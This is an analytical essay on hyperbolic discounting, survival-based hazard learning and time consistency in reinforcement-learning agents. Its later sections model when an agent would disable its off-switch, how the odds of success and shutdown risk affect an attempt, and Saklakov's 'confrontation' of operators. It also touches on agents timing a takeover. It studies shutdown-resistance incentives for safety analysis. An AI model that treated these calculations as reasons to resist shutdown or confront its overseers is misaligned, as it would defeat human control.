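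Fedus and colleagues keep the shortcut by applying it many times over. Sozou's result makes the hyperbola an average of exponentials. Replacing each hazard λ with its discount factor γ = e^(−λ) gives

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γᵗ dγ, where w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1).

At k = 1 the weight w is 1 everywhere, so the average of γᵗ over all discount factors between 0 and 1 is 1 at delay 0, 1/2 at delay 1 and 1/3 at delay 2, matching the hyperbolic discount 1/(1 + kt). At k = 0.05 the weight is 20γ¹⁹, which is concentrated near γ = 1. Since a value is a sum of discounted rewards, the hyperbolic value of a policy is the average of its exponential values, weighted by w.

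No program can learn infinitely many values, so the algorithm approximates the average:

1. It picks a finite set of discount factors, more closely spaced near 1.
2. It learns the value of each action separately for each factor, with the usual shortcut. A single neural network processes the state, and a small output layer for each factor turns the result into values.
3. It multiplies each value by w(γ) and by the gap to the next factor, and adds the results up.
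4. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

The idea of combining many exponential learners comes from Kurth-Nelson and Redish's earlier work on the brain. In their model, each learner has its own discount factor, and the agent samples among the learners instead of averaging their values.

Fedus and colleagues have to cap the highest discount factor because learning can become unstable as γ approaches 1. The cap affects long delays most. With k = 0.05 and no factors above 0.99, the average would give a reward at delay 100 only 30% of its correct weight. The exact result also requires all the learners to evaluate the same policy. If each one learns the value of the best policy for its own γ, the average mixes the values of different policies and may not be the hyperbolic value of any of them.

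### Pathworld

Fedus and colleagues first tried the method in a small test environment called Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice among several paths. Path i takes i² steps and pays a reward of i at the end, so path 2 pays 2 after 4 steps and path 5 pays 5 after 25. The agents trained without risk but discounted the reward. The evaluation had no discounting, but each episode had a hidden hazard drawn from Sozou's prior with k = 0.05, and an agent that died before reaching the end of its path got nothing.

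The true expected reward for path i is i/(1 + 0.05i²). Paths 4 and 5 tie for the best, at 2.22. An agent that treats the mean hazard of 0.05 as certain would choose path 3, which is worth 2.07. An agent with γ = 0.99 would choose path 7, expecting 4.28 but getting 2.03 on average.

Fedus and colleagues measured how far each agent's estimates were from the true values, as a mean squared error over all paths:

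| True hazard | Agent | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential prior, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 (correct) | 0.002 |
| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 |
| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 |
| | Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 |
| | Exponential, five different factors | 0.566 to 2.809 |
| Uniform prior, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.235 |
| | Exponential, γ = 0.975 | 0.266 |
| | Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 0.470 |
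| | Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 4.029 |

The error of 0.002 confirms that the approximation works, but we would expect an agent with the correct prior to get the correct values. The cases where the agent's prior is wrong are more informative. Fedus and colleagues conclude from them that hyperbolic discounting is still preferable, which seems too strong. The best exponential agent had a smaller error than the hyperbolic agents with k = 0.025 and k = 0.2, and under the uniform prior the gap between 0.235 and 0.266 is small.

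Better value estimates also don't always lead to better choices. Fedus and colleagues note that an exponential agent with γ = 0.975 picks the right path despite errors in its estimates, though it might choose badly from a different set of paths. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 would choose path 2, which is worth only 1.67, less than the path chosen by the exponential agent with γ = 0.99. So an agent whose discount curve has the right shape can still choose worse than one whose curve has the wrong shape, if its k is far enough off.

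### Atari

The second test used Atari 2600 video games, a standard benchmark at the time. Fedus and colleagues added their method to Rainbow, which was then a strong game-playing agent, and called the result Hyper-Rainbow. Hyper-Rainbow beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game.

Unlike Rainbow, Hyper-Rainbow learns values for many discount factors and acts on their hyperbolic average. To separate the effects of these two changes, Fedus and colleagues built Multi-Rainbow, which also learns values for many discount factors but acts on the values for only one. Multi-Rainbow did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow, and the difference was not significant. The improvement over Rainbow therefore seems to have come from learning over many time horizons, which gives the shared network more to learn from, rather than from acting hyperbolically.

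Even that benefit depended on the rest of the agent. Learning over many horizons improved a simpler agent, C51, on 9 of 10 games. But it hurt performance on 4 of the 10 games when combined with the component of Rainbow that replays the most surprising experiences more often.

The Atari result is weak evidence about whether hyperbolic discounting helps under an uncertain hazard, because these games hardly have one. Their main added randomness is that the console sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. Fedus and colleagues expect hyperbolic discounting to help only when the hazard is unknown and the agent has to choose between a small early reward and a large late one. If there is one true hazard, a single γ is optimal.

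### Work since 2019

Later experiments complicate the Atari finding. Ali (2023), in *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*, summarizes tests in games that generate new levels automatically, so the agent meets levels it never saw in training. In these games, learning over many horizons was not enough by itself, and performance also depended on whether the agent acted on hyperbolic or exponential values. In related work with a different type of learning algorithm, hyperbolic discounting did better than the standard version. New levels could plausibly make the agent uncertain about danger, but Ali doesn't report a measured hazard, so the reason for the improvement is unclear.

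Ali also proposes, as future research, to estimate the hazard directly with survival analysis, as a medical researcher would estimate the death rate in a group of patients. An agent with a good estimate could go back to a single γ. Tannira and Bettencourt derive a discount rate from a specific hazard, human mortality, but they use an assumed mortality curve instead of measured death rates. They model retirement as a choice of when to stop building up a reward, and discount by a mortality rate that rises with age. The model gives retirement ages between 62 and 67, close to those in the United States, but only by assuming a mortality of about 0.7% a year at age 65, when life tables give roughly 1% to 1.6%.

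Schultheis and colleagues replace the collection of exponential learners with a single equation in continuous time. When the hazard is known and constant, the equation for the best policy contains the fixed rate λ. They substitute a hazard that changes with time. For a gamma prior, this is the average hazard among agents that have survived so far. The value of a state then also depends on the time, so the best action in the same situation can differ between step 10 and step 1,000. Fedus and colleagues' agent can't change its action in this way, because its values and policy don't depend on time. To solve the equation, Schultheis and colleagues train a neural network to satisfy it at randomly sampled states and times. They demonstrate the method on two simulated problems.

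*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (Ko and Huh, 2026) distinguishes two ways to apply a hyperbolic discount function as time passes. An agent with k = 0.05 initially gives a weight of 0.67 to a reward 10 steps away. If it updates on having survived 100 steps, its weight for a reward 10 steps later is s(110)/s(100), or 0.92. If it restarts the same curve at every step, the weight is still 0.67. Only the agent that updates treats its discount function as a survival probability throughout, and this difference determines whether an agent keeps to its plans. Ko and Huh's method handles both cases. It first trains a rough policy in a simulator. Then it simulates many runs from a given state and time, measures how a small change in the state would affect the total reward, and uses this to choose a better action.

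Ko and Huh tested the survival version by steering a randomly drifting system towards a target under a gamma prior. Their policy had an error between 0.015 and 0.030, depending on the prior. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, had errors of 0.22 to 0.25. Schultheis and colleagues' approach, which trains a neural network to satisfy the equation, had errors of 1.1 to 1.7. The comparison with PPO is not quite even, because Ko and Huh's method needs a differentiable simulator and PPO doesn't. The rough policy alone had errors of 0.04 to 0.06, so much of the advantage comes from the simulator.

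Other recent work relaxes assumptions behind the derivation. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines general discount functions with agents that aren't risk-neutral. Fedus and colleagues left open the case in which the hazard depends on the agent's own policy. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* studies a version of this case in which the probability of continuing depends on whether the agent violates its constraints. In that setting, adding a constant to every reward is no longer harmless, because it gives the agent an extra reason to survive.

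### Other routes to the same curve

If a hyperbolic discount curve comes entirely from uncertainty about a constant hazard, the prior over that hazard must be Sozou's, because different priors have different Laplace transforms. But we need separate evidence that the curve comes from this uncertainty, since agents can discount hyperbolically without any hazard.

*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) gives two examples of hyperbolic discounting without any hazard. In the first, an agent can invest a reward r at simple interest, so that it grows to r(1 + kt) after t steps. The agent should then be indifferent between 1 unit at delay t and 1/(1 + kt) units now, even if both are safe. In the second, an animal tries to maximize its food per minute. If an immediate meal takes m minutes to eat, the same meal t minutes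 later is worth 1/(1 + t/m) as much.

A patient agent with imperfect foresight can also appear to discount hyperbolically. Suppose its forecasts of future rewards are noisy, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t. The agent should then rely less on distant forecasts and more on its prior expectation. The weight on each forecast is 1/(1 + at), where a is the variance of the noise per step divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. If the prior expectation is zero, this has the same effect as hyperbolic discounting, even though the agent expects to survive.

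An agent may also discount the future because of both hazard and impatience. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) study people who doubt that a promised payoff will arrive, and treat that doubt as adding to pure time preference. In the notation used for agents, the discount function becomes ρᵗ/(1 + kt). With ρ = 0.99 and k = 0.05, the discount rate starts at about 0.06 and falls toward 0.01. Over short delays, this curve would be hard to tell from a pure hyperbola.

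Researchers can test the hazard explanation in people by asking them how likely a delayed reward is to arrive. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* splits Sozou's account into two assumptions: that this probability falls hyperbolically with delay, and that people value a reward at its size times the probability. Story and colleagues report that the first assumption held in the experiment, and that people whose estimates fell faster also discounted more steeply. This supports Sozou, but a correlation doesn't establish that people discount only because of the risk. The risk also can't be mainly death, because according to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those observed in experiments on humans and animals. The perceived risk that an experimenter won't pay is a better candidate.

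An artificial agent's discount curve can have even less to do with its beliefs about the hazard. Hyper-Rainbow discounted hyperbolically because its programmers chose the weights w(γ), and it would have done so even in a game with no danger. Sozou's prior would justify this discounting, but Hyper-Rainbow's training didn't require it to estimate how likely it was to be stopped.

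## Does surviving make such an agent change its plans?

Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. But if they can choose again after 30 days, they take the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* that even a rational agent can change its mind like this if it has the wrong kind of discount function. One example is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a payment t days away by 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.2 per day, the $110 is worth more than the $100 at first (15.3 against 14.3), but less once the $100 is due (91.7 against 100).

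A *time-consistent* agent still prefers its earlier plan when the time comes to carry it out, unless it has learned something relevant. Sozou derived hyperbolic discounting from uncertainty about a constant hazard. An agent with that uncertainty is time-consistent despite its hyperbolic discounting, because any change in its preferences comes from what it has learned about its hazard by still running.

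Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, raise this as an objection to Sozou's account. They use an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on their tax return on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. As April 1 approaches, many decide to put it off. Suppose they discount the chore because it might disappear, for instance if Congress repeals the tax laws or a relative offers to do the work. By the end of March neither has happened, so someone who was unsure how likely such an event was should now think it less likely, which gives them no new reason to postpone.

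Dasgupta and Maskin trace the confusion to two uses of the term "hyperbolic discounting". Sozou uses it to compare two different choices, one between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and the other between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31. Other economists use it for a single choice that the agent considers twice, once from a distance and once when the earlier reward is close. An uncertain hazard explains why an agent is more patient in the more distant of Sozou's choices, but not why it would change its mind about a single choice as the earlier reward gets closer.

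### Updating on survival

An agent with Sozou's prior can work out what its survival implies using Bayes' rule:

1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density, (1/k)e^(−λ/k), by e^(−λτ), the chance of surviving to time τ under hazard λ.
2. The product is proportional to e^(−λ(1/k + τ)), which is another exponential density. Its mean is 1/(1/k + τ), or k/(1 + kτ).
3. At time τ, the agent therefore discounts a reward t steps later by 1/(1 + k′t), where k′ = k/(1 + kτ).

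The discount function is still a hyperbola, but flatter. An agent with k = 0.05 starts with an even chance of lasting another 20 steps. After 100 steps, it has an even chance of lasting another 120. *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) proves that a gamma prior also keeps its shape while its mean falls.

Suppose an agent with k = 1 can have either 10 units at time 10 or 15 units at time 12, and can change its choice until time 10. The table compares an agent that updates on its survival with one that restarts from its original prior at every step:

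| Time | 10 units, restarting | 15 units, restarting | 10 units, updating | 15 units, updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.88 | 5.45 | 6.92 |
| 7 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 7.27 | 9.23 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 12.69 |

At time 0 both agents prefer the 15 units. The restarting agent becomes indifferent at time 7 and then switches. At time 10 it values the 15 units at 15/(1 + 2), or 5. The updating agent now has k′ = 1/11, so it values them at 15/(1 + 2/11), or about 12.7, and keeps to its plan.

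To the updating agent, the 15 units are worth 1.27 times as much as the 10 units at every time in the table. Its choice only matters if it reaches time 10, so its plan at time 0 was already calculated for the case where it does, using the chance of surviving from time 10 to time 12.

As the agent survives from time 0 to time 10, the gap between the two values grows from 0.24 to 2.69, but their ratio stays the same, so an agent that was indifferent at time 0 would still be indifferent at time 10. Dasgupta and Maskin's claim that surviving should make such an agent even more resolved to keep to its plan is therefore slightly too strong. The agent does become more patient in new choices, where the delay counts from the present. At time 0, it would have preferred 10 units immediately to 15 units two steps later.

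### When restarting is right

An agent should return to its original prior when it faces a new hazard. Suppose an agent sells its services to customers who promise to pay later, and some customers are more reliable than others. If one customer hasn't gone bankrupt after 10 steps of waiting, the agent should trust that customer more. But it has learned little about the next customer, so it should discount the next customer's promises by the original 1/(1 + kt).

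This still doesn't justify a change of plan. Suppose the agent in the table knows at time 0 that it will get a new operator at time 10, with a new hazard drawn from the same prior. At time 10, it is then right to value the 15 units at 5. But at time 0, its chance of surviving to time 12 is 1/11 × 1/3 = 1/33. It therefore values the 15 units at 0.45 and the 10 units at 0.91, so it plans to take the 10 units from the start. If the new operator comes as a surprise, the agent does change its plan, but only because it has learned something relevant.

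If the hazard stays the same, restarting is a mistake that can leave the agent worse off. Suppose an agent starts with a claim to the 10 units, pays a small fee at time 0 to swap it for the 15, and pays again at time 8 to swap back. It ends up with 10 units minus two fees, which is worse than doing nothing. Prelec, in *Decreasing Impatience*, shows that in such two-stage problems, people whose impatience falls more sharply with delay more often choose options that are plainly worse than an available alternative.

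A restarting agent may also never act. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) gives the example of a smoker who discounts by 1/(1 + t) and never quits.

Suppose the cost of quitting grows in proportion to e^(t/2). For a smoker who doesn't update on survival, the discounted cost is always lowest one unit of time ahead, at 0.82 of the cost of quitting now, so the smoker always plans to quit one unit later. A smoker who updates makes the same plan at time 0 but quits at time 1, because that is still the best time to quit. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* describes two remedies for people who don't update. They can bind their future selves to the plan, or choose only plans that their future selves will want to follow.

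Fedus and colleagues' Hyper-Rainbow is a restarting agent, so its plans could change in the same way.

### Which agents keep to their plans

Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that can weight future rewards differently at each age. They prove that it is time-consistent in every environment if and only if its later weights are rescaled copies of its original ones. Rescaling doesn't change which plan the agent prefers, because it multiplies the value of every plan by the same number.

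An agent that updates on survival passes the test. At time τ, its weight on a reward at time t is s(t)/s(τ), which is its original weight s(t) divided by the same number for every reward. An agent that restarts uses s(t − τ) instead, which is a rescaled copy of s(t) only if s is exponential. The economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that agents that restart are consistent only if they discount exponentially.

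Halevy applies the same idea to an agent with both a hazard and pure time preference. The agent has a cake to eat over time, and the rest of the cake may vanish at any moment. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, it is time-consistent if and only if its *pure time preference* is exponential, whatever the shape of the hazard. Its weights are then ρᵗs(t), where s(t) can have any shape. With ρ = 0.9, the ratio in the earlier example falls from 1.27 to 1.03 but is again the same at every time, so the agent still waits for the 15 units.

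Halevy also proves that a time-consistent agent becomes less impatient at longer delays if and only if its hazard falls. For example, suppose that 20% of promises are never kept, the rest always are, and the agent has no pure time preference. It prefers $100 today to a promise of $110 in a year, which is worth $88. But it prefers $110 in eleven years to $100 in ten, since both promises carry the same 20% risk. If it is offered the $100 after ten years, it learns that the promise was genuine, so it waits for the $110 as planned.

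According to Halevy, the experiments on diminishing impatience known in 2005 had all tested people at a single point in time. They showed that people are more patient about distant choices, but not that the same people would later reverse those choices, which weakens the evidence that people are inconsistent.

Halevy credits Omar Azfar with showing earlier, in 1999, that an agent with exponential time preference and an unknown constant hazard makes time-consistent decisions, even though its discount rate appears to fall. Azfar also noted that an agent unsure of its *discount rate*, as in Martin Weitzman's model, is time-inconsistent. The cases differ because surviving another year is evidence about the hazard, but not about how much one ought to care about the future.

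An inconsistent agent can do very badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the present step and the next one. It can stop and collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. At every step it prefers to wait for the slightly larger reward at the next, so it waits forever and gets nothing. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that the loss is limited by the total difference between the weights the agent uses at successive steps, so small inconsistencies, such as those from rounding errors in γ, can't cause such a large loss.

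If an agent knows that its preferences will change, it can treat its later selves as other players in a game. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can take a reward now, which it values at 8, or continue with a plan it values at 9. But it can foresee that at the next step it will abandon the plan for an alternative it now values at only 5, so it should take the 8. This method doesn't always give a single answer. The agent that waits forever has two equilibria, one in which it stops at odd steps and one in which it stops at even steps.

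In *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013), Lattimore and Hutter proposed a discount function that makes an agent more farsighted with age without making its plans inconsistent. A reward at time t gets the weight t^(−β), where β is above 1 and t counts from the agent's first step, so the distance the agent looks ahead grows in proportion to its age. An agent that starts with a gamma prior and updates on survival behaves the same way. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation* (2017), Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues reproduced several of these theoretical results in simulations with exponential, hyperbolic and power discounting.

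### Uncertainty about when a reward arrives

If an uncertain hazard can't explain why people and animals change their minds, uncertainty about *when* a reward will arrive might, as Dasgupta and Maskin propose. They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but not both. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and either fruit might ripen early. Crows may eat the fruit first, but this hazard is constant and the bird knows it.

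Suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and should be ripe at time 10, and the blackberries are worth 12 and should be ripe at time 20. Each has a 4% chance of ripening in each unit of time before then, and the crows' hazard is 0.05. At time 0, the raspberries have an expected value of 6.79 and the blackberries 6.95, so the bird watches the blackberries. If nothing has ripened by time 5, the values are 8.05 and 7.75, and the bird switches to the raspberries.

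The blackberries were attractive largely because they might ripen early, and that is now less likely. The raspberries are also less likely to ripen early, but this matters less because they are worth less and due soon anyway. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if the bird is ever indifferent between the two, it prefers the later, larger reward before that moment and the earlier, smaller one afterwards.

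The result depends on some assumptions about timing. If only the raspberries could ripen early during some period, then a period without ripe fruit would count against the raspberries instead. Dasgupta and Maskin show that the result still holds in a fairly wide range of other cases, including ones where the fruit may be late.

The blackbird's switch is time-consistent because it responds to new information. At time 0, the bird would have no reason to prevent itself from switching later. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that animals evolved an urge to switch because switching usually benefits them, and that the urge misleads them when a reward can't arrive early.

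This fits experiments in which pigeons chose between a small early reward and a large late one at fixed times. Many pigeons that chose the large reward later switched to the small one. They could also peck a key that removed the chance to switch. Few pecked it often at first, but those that eventually did were mostly the ones that had often switched. The pattern supports the model, though it would also fit any other account in which pigeons have an urge to switch and learn to control it.

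### What AIXI learns by surviving

An agent that updates on survival keeps to its plans, but it can still misjudge its hazard. The clearest results concern *AIXI*, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner that no computer could run. AIXI considers, roughly, every environment that a computer program could describe. It gives more weight to those with shorter programs and updates the weights as it gains experience.

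In some of these environments, the probabilities of everything that AIXI could observe next add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it observes nothing more and takes no more actions. (The same paper shows that whether an agent avoids or seeks death can depend on whether its rewards are positive or negative.)

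If the true environment is safe, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death correctly tends to zero. But Martin and colleagues prove that the estimate also tends to zero in a dangerous environment if AIXI keeps surviving.

To see why, suppose that the true environment has a 1% risk of death at each step, and that a safe twin gives the same observations in the same proportions without the risk. AIXI survives each step with probability 99% in the dangerous environment and 100% in the safe one, so each step it survives multiplies its belief in the dangerous environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.99. This relative belief falls to 37% of its original level after 100 steps and to 0.004% after 1,000. Only AIXI's death would be evidence for the dangerous environment, and AIXI can't learn from that.

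This shows that AIXI comes to give more weight to the safe twin than to the true environment, but AIXI also considers many other dangerous environments. To account for these, Martin and colleagues sum the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the safe twin's over an endless run. The expected sum is finite, so the differences must shrink to zero. The proof relies on AIXI's particular prior and doesn't apply to every agent that learns this way.

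Actions that AIXI has never tried are an exception. Suppose it can either stay where it is, which is safe, or jump off a cliff, which is certain death. If AIXI believes that jumping is deadly, it never jumps. The dangerous environment and its safe twin then predict the same experience, so AIXI's relative belief in the two doesn't change. AIXI becomes certain that it will live forever, but it may still believe that it would die if it jumped. Similarly, an agent that has always obeyed its operators may continue to believe that they would shut it down if it disobeyed. An agent that has disobeyed many times and is still running will grow more confident that it can disobey safely.

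These results are about death only if the missing probability represents death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it is just as natural to interpret it as total ignorance about what comes next. Under that interpretation, the same mathematics would show that AIXI's ignorance disappears, not that AIXI stops expecting to die.

### After a long run without a shutdown

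Agents less idealized than AIXI can also become overconfident. Suppose an agent with Sozou's prior and k = 0.05 has a true hazard of 0.01. If it is still running after 1,000 steps, it estimates its hazard at 0.00098, about a tenth of the true value. But only about one in 22,000 such agents lasts that long. If hazards vary as the prior assumes, most of the agents that reach step 1,000 have very low hazards, and the estimate is correct on average. Survival is therefore misleading only if the prior gives too much weight to low hazards.

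The agent can also learn from what happens to similar agents. Suppose it knows that they face the same hazard it does, and that operators have shut down 10 of them over a combined 1,000 steps. Starting from the same prior, it should estimate the hazard at 11/1,020, or about 0.011. With no shutdowns over those 1,000 steps, the estimate would be 1/1,020.

Surviving for a long time also increases what the agent expects to lose from a shutdown. If the agent with k = 0.05 earns 1 unit per step, it initially expects to collect about 79 units over the next 1,000 steps. Once it has survived those steps, it expects to collect about 697 over the next 1,000. It would therefore expect to lose almost nine times as much if it were told to shut down then, even though it was fully patient throughout.

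All this assumes a constant hazard. Halevy considers a hazard that starts at an unknown level and grows exponentially with age. If the prior over the starting level is exponential, the average hazard among survivors falls only if the prior's mean is higher than the growth rate. With a mean of 0.05 and growth of 2% per step, the average falls to about 0.022 after 100 steps, even though each agent's hazard is rising. With growth of 10% per step, the average rises.

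Operators may also retire agents on a schedule. Suppose a company replaces every agent after exactly 5,000 steps, and one agent wrongly assumes a constant hazard with k = 0.05. At step 4,900, it would put its chance of lasting past step 5,000 at 98%.

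## What changes when the agent can affect its own risk of shutdown?

Suppose two agents have γ = 0.95, one because it is impatient and the other because it expects a 5% chance of shutdown at each step. Both can permanently disable their off-switches. The impatient agent would gain nothing by doing so, since it expected no shutdown, and it would stay just as impatient. The other agent would gain a great deal and stop discounting, because it would no longer expect to be shut down.

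### The price of removing the risk

Suppose an agent earns r at every step, starting with a reward that it is about to receive for certain. With pure time preference ρ and shutdown probability p, its total discount factor is ρ(1 − p), so its value is r/(1 − ρ(1 − p)). If it removes the risk for good, its discount factor rises to ρ and its value to r/(1 − ρ). The most it would pay for this, in units of reward, is the difference:

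r/(1 − ρ) − r/(1 − ρ(1 − p)).

The three agents below all have γ = 0.95. The numbers here and in the later examples are illustrations calculated from the model, not measurements of real systems.

| Agent | ρ | p | Value with the risk | Value without it | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient, expects no shutdown | 0.95 | 0 | 20r | 20r | 0 |
| Patient | 0.99 | about 0.040 | 20r | 100r | 80r |
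| Very patient | 0.999 | about 0.049 | 20r | 1,000r | 980r |

All three agents value their future at 20r, so they would give up the same amount to avoid a single threat. In Thornley's setting, as Thorstad describes it, an agent can leave a shutdown button as it is, or lower or raise the chance that somebody presses it. Suppose each agent can lower the chance of one particular press from 50% to 10% without changing its risk afterwards. This adds 40 percentage points to its chance of keeping a future worth 20r, so it would give up as much as 8r for that reduction. An overseer could not tell the agents apart by watching them deal with one-off threats, because they differ only when they can change the risk permanently.

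*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a general condition for resisting shutdown. An agent that maximizes discounted reward won't choose to switch off if continuing has a strictly higher value. All three agents meet this condition, as does any agent that expects positive rewards, however impatient it is. The condition therefore doesn't show how much an agent would give up to stay on.

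The most reward an agent would give up to remove a shutdown risk depends on p as well as ρ. With ρ = 0.99, it would give up about 50r to remove a risk of 1% per step and about 91r to remove a risk of 10%. The amount less than doubles when the risk increases tenfold because the agent's future is worth only 100r without any risk, and a 1% risk already reduces that by about half. A fully patient agent, with ρ = 1, would give up any finite amount to remove even a tiny risk, because an endless stream of undiscounted rewards has infinite value.

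Most of the agent's gain from reducing its risk of shutdown comes from removing the last part of that risk. With ρ = 0.99, cutting the risk from 10% to 5% is worth 7.6r to the agent, while cutting it from 5% to zero is worth 83r. A second way to stop the agent can therefore reduce what it gains by disabling the main switch. If this backup leaves a 1% risk of shutdown whatever happens to the main switch, disabling the main switch is worth 41r instead of 91r.

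### Attempts that can fail

An agent that tries to disable its switch may fail, and its operators may then shut it down. Suppose an attempt costs nothing in itself and succeeds with probability q, but failure ends the agent before its next reward. The attempt is worth q × r/(1 − ρ), and leaving the switch alone is worth r/(1 − ρ(1 − p)). The agent should therefore try only if

q > (1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ(1 − p)).

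For the three agents with γ = 0.95, the required chance of success is 100% for the impatient one, 20% for the patient one and 2% for the very patient one. With ρ held at 0.99, it depends on the risk as follows:

| Shutdown probability per step | What the agent loses if it fails | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91r | 91% |
| 1% | 50r | 50% |
| 5% | 17r | 17% |
| 10% | 9r | 9% |

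An agent that expects an early shutdown accepts poor odds because it has little to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026) similarly argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that threatening a misaligned AI with legal punishment won't deter it if it already expects its owners to turn it off, just as further penalties can't deter someone who already faces execution. In the model, the threat of shutdown most deters agents that would otherwise expect to keep running.

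Salib and Goldstein also argue that an off-switch doesn't have to be perfect to discourage a conflict. How reliable it has to be depends on the normal risk of shutdown and the agent's ρ. If operators normally shut down 1% of agents per step, a last-resort switch that stops a rebelling agent half the time is about enough to deter one with ρ = 0.99. The switch has to work about 91% of the time if the normal risk is 10% and ρ is still 0.99, or if the risk is 1% but ρ is 0.999.

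In the discussion of his essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, but most don't devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company. Their choices depend on the effort and the odds as well as on how much they want the money. Carlsmith accepts that his earlier work on power-seeking could have been clearer about this, and he now sees no very clean argument that an AI would seek power if takeover is difficult for it.

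The formulas above assume that the agent earns the same r with or without human control, but the amounts may differ. An agent that depends on people for electricity and repairs may earn less on its own. With ρ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, if it would earn less than half as much, it shouldn't disable the switch, even if the attempt is certain to succeed and uses no resources. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to want all of an agent's time for their own purposes, so an agent whose goals differ from its owner's may earn very little under control. If it earns only 0.2r under control and r afterwards, a chance of success of about 10% is enough to justify disabling the switch.

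Participants in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay disagree about which of these cases is more realistic. One argues that an AI could get rich through trade and compromise, so a takeover might not be worthwhile even if it were easy. Another expects what humans can offer instead to be worth almost nothing to an AI that doesn't share human values. The model can't settle this disagreement because r is one of its assumptions.

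### Saklakov's model of confrontation

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks. At each step under human control, the AGI earns r and faces a fixed probability p of permanent shutdown. It can instead "confront" its operators, for example by disabling the off-switch or using force. Confrontation always succeeds and permanently removes the risk, but it carries a one-time penalty C.

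Saklakov writes γ for pure time preference alone, which is ρ here. The AGI also earns no reward during the step in which it confronts. In the notation used here, the two options are worth:

- r/(1 − ρ(1 − p)) if it never confronts
- −C + ρr/(1 − ρ) if it confronts at once

Saklakov calls the second value minus the first the *confrontation incentive*, written Δ. It is positive if C is below ρr/(1 − ρ) − r/(1 − ρ(1 − p)), which is the value of removing the risk minus the one reward that the AGI gives up. With ρ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, removing the risk is worth 49.75r, so the threshold for C is 48.75r. The AGI gains about 47.75r by confronting if C is r, and loses about 1.25r if C is 50r. With ρ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the threshold is 3.74r.

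Confrontation takes a whole step, and the reward lost in that step matters little to a patient agent but a lot to an impatient one. Saklakov proves that, if confrontation has no other penalty, an AGI confronts only if ρ is above (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which is about 0.91 for a 1% risk of shutdown at each step. Saklakov concludes that an agent with ρ = 0.5 essentially never confronts, even when that risk is 50%. It would give up as much as 0.67r to remove the risk, but not the full r that confrontation requires. The threshold therefore depends on how long an attempt takes compared with the steps in which the agent earns its rewards. If the AGI could disable the switch without interrupting its work, it would do so at any ρ above zero.

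Saklakov also claims that, for almost any reward function with no penalty for harming humans, the AGI has a positive incentive to confront. Saklakov bases this claim on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. But avoiding shutdown can lose an agent more reward than it gains. In Saklakov's example, the AGI that would lose 50r by confronting has an ordinary reward function, and it does better by complying.

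Saklakov assumes that an aligned AGI's penalty for confrontation, C, exceeds any possible gain, which directly implies that the AGI never confronts. The penalty needed to prevent confrontation depends on ρ. With a 1% risk, 50r is enough at ρ = 0.99, but at ρ = 0.999 the penalty would have to be over 900r. Thorstad objects to arguments for shutdown resistance on the grounds that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, so the fact that survival helps with one of them doesn't show that resistance is best overall. Anyone using Saklakov's model therefore has to estimate C from the whole set of goals.

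### Waiting for a better chance

Saklakov compares only two plans, confronting at once and never confronting. If the model's parameters stay fixed over time, no other plan can beat both. An AGI that waits one step and then confronts gets r plus ρ(1 − p) times the value of confronting. This is better than confronting now only if confronting is worth less than r/(1 − ρ(1 − p)), which is the value of never confronting, and in that case never confronting is better still. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complicated if waiting made success more likely or less costly.

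*Can the AI afford to wait* describes an AI's dilemma about when to act. If it acts too early, it may not have the resources to succeed. But if it waits, it may lose its chance for reasons unrelated to anything it did. Its developers may change its goals with new alignment techniques, or abandon it because a competitor has released a better model or the board has fired the chief executive.

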